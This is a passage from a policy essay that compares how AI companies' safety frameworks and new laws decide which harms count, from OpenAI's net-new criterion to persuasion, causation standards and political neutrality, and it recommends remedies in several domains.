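The net new criterion resembles the but-for test but covers more than harms AI creates. OpenAI counts an outcome as net new if people could not have achieved it "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". A harm that existed before AI can therefore qualify once AI makes it big enough, cheap enough to cause or available to enough people.

Suppose that in 2021 a gang of 20 skilled hackers could have shut down 50 hospitals for $2 million, and that an AI system now lets one untrained person do the same for $2,000. The harm is net new if it is described as "one untrained person shuts down 50 hospitals for $2,000," but not if it is described as "criminals shut down 50 hospitals." The patients suffer just as much either way, but cost and skill still matter because such attacks would probably become more common. Far more people have $2,000 than have $2 million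 and 20 skilled hackers.

The drawback of this flexibility is that, as with the claims about cheating, the result can depend on the wording. Almost anything counts as net new if someone describes it in enough detail. For example, having a machine write 10,000 personal rejection letters in an hour for $3 would count, because nobody could have done that in 2021. The severity criterion excludes such cases, so the net new criterion is useful only in combination with the others.

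The 2021 baseline is fixed, so it avoids the drift described earlier. Language models already existed in 2021, which is why the criterion also excludes access to frontier AI from the baseline. But OpenAI gives 2021 only as an example, and its thresholds don't all use that year. It measures help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021 and help with AI research against its own researchers' work in 2024, while its cyberattack thresholds have no date.

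OpenAI also considers rivals' models when it decides how strong its safeguards must be. In effect, it uses a pre-AI baseline to choose which risks to track and a post-AI baseline to decide how much protection they need. A rival's careless release can therefore lead OpenAI to weaken its safeguards against a risk, but cannot by itself lead it to stop tracking that risk.

### Amplified and created pathways

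Once OpenAI decides to track a capability, it sorts models by a distinction very close to the one between amplified and created harms. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a High capability as one that "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm" and a Critical capability as one that could introduce unprecedented new pathways.

For biology, a model is rated High if it gives novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. It is rated Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or if it can carry out the whole process on its own when connected to the right equipment. For cyberattacks, a High model might automate attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. A Critical model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many of the best-protected systems on its own.

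OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it must also have them during development, because a model that could break into hardened systems is dangerous inside the company even before release.

OpenAI's categories classify pathways to harm, while a harm claim is about the people harmed. If a novice who could never have made a biological weapon alone makes a known one with a chatbot's help and kills someone, the victim would be alive without AI. By the but-for test, AI created that harm, yet OpenAI would rate the model High, its level for amplifying existing pathways. If the claim is instead about deaths from biological attacks in general, AI amplified an existing harm. A company that wants to compare its levels with a harm claim first has to decide whether the claim is about particular harms or a general kind of harm.

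In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. In response, the company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. It also expanded its monitoring, which took roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models used to produce their output. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, the first the company had given any model.

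OpenAI slowed down in response to both the rating and a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI said it would revise the framework and needed an approach that went beyond it. In September, it was still applying the 2025 thresholds.

### How other companies choose

OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework, published two months earlier, partly inspired its criteria. Meta also looked for outcomes that were plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. It assigned a model its highest level of risk only if the model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario.

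That wording applies the but-for test to a single model, so it fails as the test did for the dental clinic. If two models can each guide an attack, neither uniquely enables it. Meta partly made up for this with a lower risk level for models that provide significant uplift but not enough for an attack. It planned not to release those models to the public until it had reduced the risk.

The Frontier Model Forum uses a looser standard, heightened marginal risk, which a harm can meet even if it was possible before AI. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework has a similar standard. Several of its thresholds depend on whether a model's help would result in additional expected harm "at severe scale".

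Anthropic's July 2026 policy sets four thresholds. They cover help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with new ones, AI systems that could sabotage important work, and automated research in fields such as AI. For known weapons, a model crosses the threshold if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical training.

| Framework | A model matters if it ... | Compared with |
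|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | makes possible a severe outcome at a new scale or cost, or by new people | Tools of about 2021, without frontier AI |
| Meta, 2025, highest level | uniquely enables a catastrophe | A world without that model |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | adds expected harm at severe scale | The risk without the model's help |
| Anthropic, 2026, known weapons | significantly helps people with basic training | No stated date |

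The same danger can count under one of these wordings but not another. Suppose a well-funded group has one chance in 1,000 each year of carrying out an attack that kills 10,000 people, and a new model raises that to three in 1,000. The model adds 20 expected deaths a year (0.002 × 10,000). This could count under Google DeepMind's wording, though someone would still have to decide how much additional harm is enough. It would not count under Meta's highest level, because the group could already have succeeded without the model. Under OpenAI's wording, it would depend on whether the description of the attack included a lower cost or a larger scale.

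Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes a more careful test of causation. One way to cross it is for AI to progress twice as fast as it would without significant help from AI. In Anthropic's example, companies normally triple both their computing power and how efficiently they use it each year, a combined improvement of 9 times. Doubling that speed means making two years' progress in one, an improvement of 81 times (9 × 9).

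A doubling meets the test only if it is also plausible that automation is substantially responsible, rather than extra staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity. Economists faced the same problem when they tried to separate AI's effect on hiring from that of interest rates. The threshold also applies if the doubling has not happened yet but Anthropic expects it.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

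OpenAI has changed how it treats persuasion twice. In the first version of its framework, published in December 2023, persuasion was one of four tracked categories and had four levels of risk. At the top level, a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. The framework barred the release of any model that still rated High after safeguards. In 2024 OpenAI tested GPT-4o and judged that its persuasive writing barely reached the Medium level.

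In April 2025 OpenAI removed the persuasion category. It said that persuasion did not fit its criteria for inclusion and that many of the challenges "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". It said it would keep studying how its models persuade people and form relationships with them, and keep investigating users who ran influence campaigns. It also supported state laws on labelling the origin of AI content. The rule against using its products to manipulate political views would remain in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Mowshowitz (2026) found in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that a later revision left the document's red lines, its most basic prohibitions, unchanged.

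OpenAI did not say which of the five criteria persuasion had failed, but its explanation suggests it was severity. The framework measures severe harm in deaths, grave injuries and economic damage, so a rigged election does not count as severe unless it leads to violence or an economic crisis.

Critics of the removal argue that persuasion may be irreversible. Even if a fact-check later corrects a false belief, voters cannot take back their votes once the winner has started appointing judges or fighting a war. People also tend to regard a view they came to gradually as their own, so they may never look for a correction. If persuasion is irreversible, it could meet the criterion of irremediable harm even if each conversation has very little effect.

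A critic could also argue that the danger is net new because chatbots cost so much less than people. If a canvasser earns $20 an hour and talks to each voter for ten minutes, ten million conversations cost about $33 million. At two cents each, the same number of chatbot conversations would cost $200,000. This would only save money for a national party, which could already afford the canvassers, but it would give a small extremist group a campaign on a scale it could not afford before.

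OpenAI can draw a reasonable reply from the evidence on persuasion. The number of votes a model changes depends heavily on its reach, which a company cannot measure by testing before release. After release, the company can look for organised misuse, such as the Iranian operation that OpenAI stopped. Neither side could have relied on the large persuasion experiments at the time, because they had not yet appeared.

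Monitoring does not work for a model that anyone can download, and it is better at finding organised campaigns than at noticing that an ordinary chatbot has shifted millions of people's opinions in the same direction. OpenAI's treatment of persuasion is also hard to reconcile with its treatment of nuclear weapons, which it kept as a Research Category even though it could not fully test for them. It left persuasion off both the top list and the research list, although it had been testing for it for more than a year. Removing persuasion from the top list was defensible on the evidence available in April 2025, but leaving it off the research list as well is much harder to justify.

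### How it came back

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices meet new laws. OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The new document covers cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and "harmful manipulation", which brings back persuasion under another name. Harmful manipulation includes influence operations, election interference and other organised attempts to manipulate public opinion.

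OpenAI divides each of the other three categories into three tiers, with examples of what a model at each tier can do, but it has no tiers for harmful manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" because this is a new area of systemic risk, and believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. OpenAI already had a four-level scale for persuasion in 2023, though the area may be new to regulators.

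The two frameworks also set very different thresholds for severe harm. In the newer document, severe harm includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in property damage. In the older one, it starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The law can therefore require OpenAI to manage a harm that its own list leaves out because the harm is too small or too hard to price.

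Other companies differ on whether to include persuasion. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own. DeepMind's category covers models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. None of Anthropic's four thresholds covers mass persuasion.

### How the laws describe causation

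AI companies' safety frameworks came before regulation in California, New York and the European Union, and GovAI writes that they served as a foundation for it. Lawmakers then had to decide how closely a model must be connected to a harm before its developer has to plan for that harm.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers the risk that a model will "materially contribute" to a catastrophe. That standard avoids the problem with Meta's wording, because two chatbots can both materially contribute to an attack even if neither was necessary. It determines which risks large developers must assess and disclose, not who pays damages.

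The law also sets a baseline by excluding information that people could get in substantially similar form from a public source "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore rely on the fact that a library book contains the same information, but not on the fact that a rival's chatbot would have supplied it. This pre-AI baseline does not change as models improve, although it could become harder to apply as models write more of the public web.

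The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 took a more detailed approach. It covered harm that a developer's model "caused or materially enabled". If another person inflicted the harm, the developer's conduct counted only if it was a substantial factor and the developer could reasonably have foreseen and prevented the person's act. Unlike in Hart and Honoré's theory, a user's free choice would not have excused a developer who should have foreseen it. Before the governor signed the act that December, she and the legislature agreed on amendments that largely rewrote it to follow California's law.

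The European Union's AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. On a strict reading, a danger that much weaker models pose equally is not specific to those capabilities, so the baseline would be a world that already contains ordinary AI. The definition covers harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, as well as to health and safety.

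That breadth probably explains why persuasion came back. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the act, names the same four risks as OpenAI's newer framework, including harmful manipulation. California's list of catastrophes does not mention manipulation. The Code also treats irreversibility differently from OpenAI. A harm is more likely to count as systemic if it is hard to reverse, but a repairable one can still count.

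### The missing test for value conflicts

Measured against the four-step procedure, these rules do best at stating the harm. OpenAI's threat models specify who would act, with what help and to what end, and the severity limits give the scale of the harm. The rules usually give only the number of victims, and few state a time period. They also require a baseline, though the baseline dates range from 2021 to 2024 and some thresholds have no date.

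The frameworks' treatment of causation is reasonable for harms that have not happened yet. Companies measure what a model can help people do and infer how much it would contribute to an attack. This forecast provides little evidence of whether a model caused a harm that has already occurred.

None of the rules includes a test for a conflict of values. A complaint about what essays are for, or about who should own the gains from automation, fails the test for severity or plausibility. It then looks like a minor harm, even though it may be a serious disagreement that no safety team can settle.

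The criteria also contain unacknowledged value judgements. The smallest numbers that fit OpenAI's older definition of severe harm are 2,000 deaths or grave injuries and $200 billion of damage. If the two limits are meant to be equally bad, one death or grave injury is equivalent to $100 million of damage. On the same assumption, the limits in California's law, 50 people and $1 billion, make it equivalent to $20 million. People could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about which figure is right, or about whether the criteria should include damage to democracy.

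Anthropic comes closest to addressing such choices. Its policy commits it to explain, in regular public reports, whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The public can then see the judgement, but Anthropic still makes it on behalf of people who may bear the risk without much of the benefit.

The frameworks are defensible because they exist to prevent catastrophes, which almost nobody wants. Engineers can try to stop an epidemic without first having a theory of education or property. A company should also be wary of settling political disputes on everyone's behalf, and OpenAI reasonably said that persuasion needs solutions from society.

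The flawless-system test separates two problems with persuasion. If a chatbot wins people over with false claims, the objection disappears once it tells the truth. This is a defect that a company can measure and reduce before release. If a perfectly truthful chatbot moves millions of votes, some people will see healthy debate and others will see a company with too much influence. Only this second problem needs a public decision about values. OpenAI had put both problems in one category, so when it removed that category in 2025, it also dropped the measurable defect from its framework.

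## Choosing safety interventions once a harm is classified

False claims and political influence, which OpenAI had grouped under persuasion, need different remedies. Once a company has classified claims of harm, it can choose among several kinds of tools. The tools below are familiar, but no source matches them to the classifications in this way.

| Tool | Works well for | Works badly when |
|---|---|---|
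| Change the model's training data, training or refusals | Errors, such as invented voting deadlines | A harmful request looks like a harmless one, or people object to a system that works |
| Limit access | Severe misuse that needs rare knowledge | Anyone can download a similar model |
| Monitor use | Organised misuse that shows up across many requests | The harm comes from millions of ordinary conversations |
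| Pay for defences outside the company | Amplified harms that exploit an older weakness | Nobody knows whether the defence works |
| Hand the choice to users or public bodies | Exposed conflicts | The people choosing do not bear the cost |

### From development to impact

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) divides the path to a harm into five stages. Someone develops an AI capability, the capability spreads to users, one of them uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and that harm has a wider impact. Measures at the first two stages change which AI systems exist or who can use them. Measures at the last three are *adaptation*, which changes the society around the AI rather than the AI itself.

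In the grandchild phone scam, the software company could mark every recording as artificial, or sell only to customers who prove their identity. Adaptation can begin with avoidance, which makes an attempt harder or riskier, such as when families keep their phone numbers off public websites or police prosecute more callers. Defence stops an attempt from succeeding, as when a bank holds an unusual payment for a day. Remedy limits the damage after the money is gone, such as through a refund.

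Bernardi and colleagues think companies and governments rely too much on the early stages. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. As costs fall, regulators would have to supervise ever smaller developers. People can also cheaply remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. Refusals that stop attackers may also block legitimate users, such as students.

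Adaptation can be slow, however. Governments took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 experts, found little evidence on how well such measures work against AI risks.

Created harms usually call for measures early in the chain of events that leads to them, and amplified harms often call for later ones. For example, a bank that holds suspicious payments stops callers who impersonate a grandson, whether or not they use AI. But the classification is only a starting point, because some created harms also call for late measures. When an insurer's software replaces a clerk, the software creates the harm by working well, so the useful measures come at the end of the chain. Bernardi and colleagues note that compensation could even leave the worker financially better off.

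### What a model cannot know

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* that changing the model does little to prevent misuse. A phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a dangerous link, reads like any other work email. The danger is in the linked page, which the model never sees. The only sure way to keep a model from writing phishing emails is to have it refuse to write emails at all. Similarly, a chatbot can't tell whether an essay question is somebody's homework. Even a model that never wrote a falsehood could help a propagandist, who would ask for accurate summaries and add misleading context afterwards.

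They therefore want most defences placed where attackers use a model's output, such as in email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. They also favour monitoring, because an analyst who reviews hundreds of past requests from one account has far more information than a model judging each request as it arrives.

*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply by Cullen O'Keefe, objects to the blanket statement that AI safety is not a model property. It argues that some measures make sense inside the model and others outside it, and that people have to work out which is better in each case. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), safety engineers at the University of York, draw a similar distinction in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. They call work on a model's general behaviour "upstream" and work on a system in its place of use, such as a car on a particular kind of road, "downstream".

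Another option is to supply the missing context. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes sorting a model's answers into risk categories and checking whether the user has the credentials each category requires. For example, someone asking about advanced virology might need to belong to a recognised research institution. This would also help against attackers who split a dangerous request into several innocent-looking questions, because each answer would still need the credential.

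Suppose 10,000 researchers and ten attackers ask a model about a dangerous subject. If the model refuses everyone, it stops all the attackers but also turns away all the researchers. If it instead requires a credential, which 95% of the researchers can get and one attacker fakes, it stops nine attackers and turns away 500 researchers. Whether accepting that risk is worthwhile depends on what the tenth attacker could do. Wybitul's title overstates what the paper achieves, because the scheme is a proposal that still lacks a tested way to verify people, and Wybitul concedes that it raises problems of privacy and unequal access.

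Narayanan and Kapoor's argument holds for emails and essays, where the same text can serve good and bad purposes. It is weaker when the model itself makes the mistake, and they accept that studying models makes sense for wrong answers about elections. They also accept that refusing is sometimes justified even though it blocks legitimate uses. Many developers block all nude images because a model can't tell whether the person shown has consented. For biology, they predicted that a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to be sure of never helping a terrorist. Complaints about Fable's broad refusals partly support this prediction, but the possible harm is so severe that some overblocking is defensible.

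### Why the verdict does not set the priority

It is tempting to deal with created harms first, amplified harms next and everything else last. Three invented harms show why this can be a mistake. For each, the benefit of a measure is:

harm prevented = total harm × share the measure can reach × fraction of that share it removes

AI accounts for 5% of harm A, and a fix would remove most of that share. AI accounts for 90% of harm B, but a fix could remove only half of that share. AI plays no part in harm C, though the company could reduce it, perhaps by giving hospitals a tool that finds a kind of error that predates AI.

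| | Harm A | Harm B | Harm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total harm, in units | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share due to AI | 5% | 90% | 0% |
| What the measure removes | 80% of AI's share | 50% of AI's share | 10% of the total |
| Units prevented | 40 | 45 | 100 |

The company would prevent the most harm by working on C, which AI did not cause. The classification does limit how much harm fixing or withdrawing a system can prevent. Withdrawing the system in harm A would prevent at most 50 units, because the other 950 would happen anyway. Weakening the underlying problem by 10% would prevent twice as much.

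Cost can reverse the order. If the measures cost $1 million for A, $3 million for B and $10 million for C, each million dollars prevents 40 units of A, 15 of B and 10 of C. Reversibility can change the order again. If victims of A and C can later recover three-quarters of their losses but victims of B can recover nothing, each million dollars prevents 10 units of permanent loss from A, 15 from B and 2.5 from C, so B comes first.

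Severity needs separate attention because expected harm doesn't distinguish a rare disaster from a steady small loss. A one-in-1,000 chance of losing 100,000 units has the same expected harm as a certain loss of 100 units. A country can absorb a loss of 100 units every year, but it might never recover from losing 100,000 at once. This is a good reason for companies to keep working on safeguards against biological weapons even if the expected harm looks small.

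The company that built the model may not be the best one to act. If a public agency could achieve the same reduction in harm C for $2 million, the company should pay the agency instead of building its own tool. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) points out that businesses that deploy AI agents, which carry out tasks on people's behalf, also decide which uses to encourage, how much the agent may do without asking, and which safeguards to include.

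Ranking interventions by efficiency leaves out responsibility. A company that causes harm B owes its victims something it doesn't owe the victims of harm C. Otherwise, it could make up for careless products with donations. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers should bear some of the cost of misuse because they profit from good uses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that developers currently bear only part of the potential cost and have limited incentives to pay for wider defences. It lists $50 million from OpenAI for AI literacy and other causes, $10 million from Anthropic for economic research and policy ideas, and up to £4 million from the UK AI Security Institute. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged far more, $25 billion, but that also covers other causes. By comparison, private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024.

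### Why engineers cannot settle an exposed conflict

Alignment means making AI systems act in line with human values. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, divides it into a technical problem, how to build values into a system reliably, and a normative one, which values to build in. A complete solution to the technical problem would still leave the normative one open. For example, engineers could then reliably make a chatbot write a student's essay, as the student wants, or have it make the student struggle with the argument, as the teacher wants, but better engineering wouldn't show which choice is right.

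Some researchers hope to avoid choosing an AI's values by having it learn them from people's behaviour. Gabriel replies that somebody still has to decide whose behaviour it learns from, and whether to include people who behave badly. What people do also doesn't establish what they ought to do. Engineers can't safely build the system first and choose its values later either, because the training method may favour some values. Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise a reward, which suits moral theories about maximising happiness better than theories about rights that nobody may violate.

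Gabriel thinks the aim should be to find a fair way of choosing principles, rather than the true moral theory. Reasonable people would still disagree with the true theory, so building it into a powerful technology would impose some people's values on others. One way to do this fairly is to look for principles that people with different beliefs already share, such as human rights. Another, from the philosopher John Rawls, is to ask what people would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or place in society. A third is to combine people's views by voting or discussion.

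Each option has limits. A review of 84 documents on AI ethics found that they converged on ideas such as fairness and transparency but differed over what these meant. Private companies had written the largest share of the documents. Voting also has a mathematical limit, because no rule for combining people's rankings can satisfy a few mild conditions at once.

A company can't wait for philosophers to resolve this, because its chatbot has to respond somehow when a user asks about abortion or immigration, and a refusal is also a response. The company therefore needs a default, even for questions it has no standing to settle.

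### Neutrality as a default

Neutrality is the obvious candidate but hard to define. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that no system can be fully neutral, because even inaction can help one side, but that developers can usefully approximate neutrality. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes how Fisher and colleagues tested such approximations with nine models and 7,314 political queries. Refusing to answer scored 100% for safety but poorly for usefulness. Presenting several reasonable views scored well for fairness but risked giving users too much to read.

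Stray (2025) offers a more precise aim in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*. As many people as possible on each side should say that an answer fairly includes their perspective, and the same percentage of each side should approve. Suppose 90% of the left and 40% of the right approve of one answer, and 60% of each side approves of another. If the sides are equal in size, the first answer has the higher average approval, 65% against 60%, but Stray would choose the second. The difference matters because ordinary training tends to follow average preferences. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) warns that this averaging smooths over legitimate differences between groups. Under Stray's rule, someone must still decide which groups count as sides. The rule also suits disputes about values better than disputes about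 facts, where one side may be wrong.

Companies have begun to publish scores for political bias in their models. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. The test penalises a model for faults such as presenting political opinions as its own, covering one side more fully, or refusing without good reason. OpenAI's GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. Even the answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity did not score zero. OpenAI chose the questions and used its own model as the grader, so the test measures progress towards OpenAI's idea of neutrality, which others may not share.

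Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* reports that its models Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 95% and 96% for treating political views even-handedly. Anthropic published the method and data so that others could repeat the test. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), the company had earlier acknowledged that there is no agreed way to define or measure political bias.

Outside tests are more persuasive. Before Sweden's 2026 election, researchers had six models write about 148,000 texts on 107 political issues. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that the models favoured no single party and were usually near the middle of Swedish politics. xAI's Grok was the exception and deviated sharply on migration, crime and gender. In December 2026, US Vice President JD Vance accused the makers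 of nearly every major model of building secular, progressive views into its answers, according to Webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026). Both accounts could be right, because a model can be neutral only relative to a particular range of opinion, and the Swedish centre is to the left of the American one on many issues.

### User choice and public input

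Letting users choose avoids imposing one answer on everyone. It works well for matters that affect only the user, such as a chatbot's tone, but badly when the choice harms other people. For example, a court can't let each defendant choose a definition of fairness, and a student who has AI write their essay also affects classmates.

Personalisation can also happen without a deliberate choice, because ChatGPT can remember earlier conversations and use them in later answers. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026), published on the blog of CITP, a Princeton research centre, describes a test with 160 American users just before the midterms. Each asked the same election questions in their own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The post reports that ChatGPT endorsed a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, but that answers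 with memory on differed significantly in structure from those with it off. The low number of endorsements is reassuring. However, a user who once mentioned an employer has not asked for different political information, so companies should let people see and switch off this kind of tailoring.

Public input can give a default more legitimacy. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive questions. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model applying its Model Spec, and the two agreed about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the changes the results suggested, postponed some and rejected others.

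The consultation was useful, but OpenAI kept the final decision. It also chose the questions, interpreted the answers and did not check the proposed changes with the participants. Participants had to read English, and the 80% figure depends on how a model interpreted the Spec. In a follow-up, OpenAI had participants rate possible features of an answer from −10 to 10, which shows how strongly people care as well as what they prefer.

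Public bodies have more authority to make such choices, but they may use it to protect themselves, because a government that sets the default for political speech may also be choosing how chatbots discuss that government. PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that the US Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy statement on alleged political bias in chatbots. Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a study in which major models were likely to refuse to criticise restrictive leaders.

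Users should control what mainly affects them, and legislatures, courts and schools should decide how their own institutions use AI. For open political questions, companies should aim for something close to Stray's equal approval, publish the rule they follow, and let outsiders test it.

### Who gains from each verdict

Companies face less pressure to fix their products when people call a harm an exposed conflict. An AI company can say that society must decide what essays are for, and so avoid discussing whether its chatbot leaves students with less practice. Saying that AI created the harm gives critics a single culprit and a simple demand. Blaming AI for the whole rise in A grades attracts more attention than a careful estimate of its share. Either side may believe what it says and still look harder for evidence that supports it.

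Developers also have a reason not to investigate misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a developer that finds its model giving dangerous information can fix the model and avoid bad press, but if it finds misuse it can't prevent, it has to admit releasing a product that it knows people can misuse. They recommend that outsiders lead the testing, but outsiders have interests too. Narayanan and Kapoor note that until shortly before their essay, much of the evidence on language models and biological weapons came from groups funded by a few organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good.

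A company should publish each verdict along with the harm claim, the baseline and the evidence that would change the verdict.

Outsiders should classify the same claims as the company, without seeing its answers. Suppose a company and an independent panel each sort 40 claims and disagree about ten. If the company chose "exposed conflict" for nine of those ten, readers would have good reason to suspect bias. The panel should include people whom the company's critics trust, and everyone should disclose their funding.

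Every verdict also needs a review date. Verdicts on biological misuse should probably last no longer than six months, since models can improve before a laboratory trial is published. A verdict on jobs could last a year, because payroll data take longer to show a trend. A major new model or a serious incident should trigger an earlier review.

### Changing priorities in four domains

For bias, companies should spend less time looking for one score that proves a system fair and more time on finding errors like the one in the hospital software. They should check whether the system predicts what the institution needs to know, and whether it prefers text written by AI. Vendors of risk scores should report the reliability of the labels and the error rates for each group, and let courts and legislatures choose between them. Courts should also compare decisions made with and without the software.

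Companies should keep using refusals and verified access to prevent biological misuse, because the possible harm is extreme and permanent. Additional money should probably go to screening DNA orders and to detecting outbreaks early, which also helps against natural disease. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) notes that the US AI Action Plan requires federally funded researchers to buy DNA from suppliers that screen orders. Companies could support extending that rule to every buyer. They should also pay for independent repeats of the laboratory trial with current models, and let scientists appeal to someone outside the company when a safeguard blocks them.

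Work on misinformation should shift from preventing every fake picture to correcting what chatbots get wrong. Accurate voting information in every language is a clear, achievable goal that developers are best placed to meet. Reducing false claims in persuasive arguments should come next. Companies should keep looking for organised campaigns, because blocking single images does little when a campaign can easily replace them. They should not try to settle what counts as misinformation in a contested political argument. In the worst case, election authorities can rerun an election. Bernardi and colleagues note that Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have all done so, though they advise caution.

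Safety teams can do little about job losses, but a company's product and policy staff can do more. They can publish which tasks customers hand over completely to AI, so that governments see early which occupations are at risk, and build more tools that extend what junior workers can do. Companies should also support unemployment insurance that covers people who have never had a job, and help pay for retraining. The $10 million Anthropic announced for research and policy ideas is about 0.04% of Edlich and Slok's estimate of the wages workers lose each year. Research can't replace lost pay, and legislatures should decide who pays for the rest, rather than any company alone, because they can tax the gains and are accountable to the people who lose their jobs.
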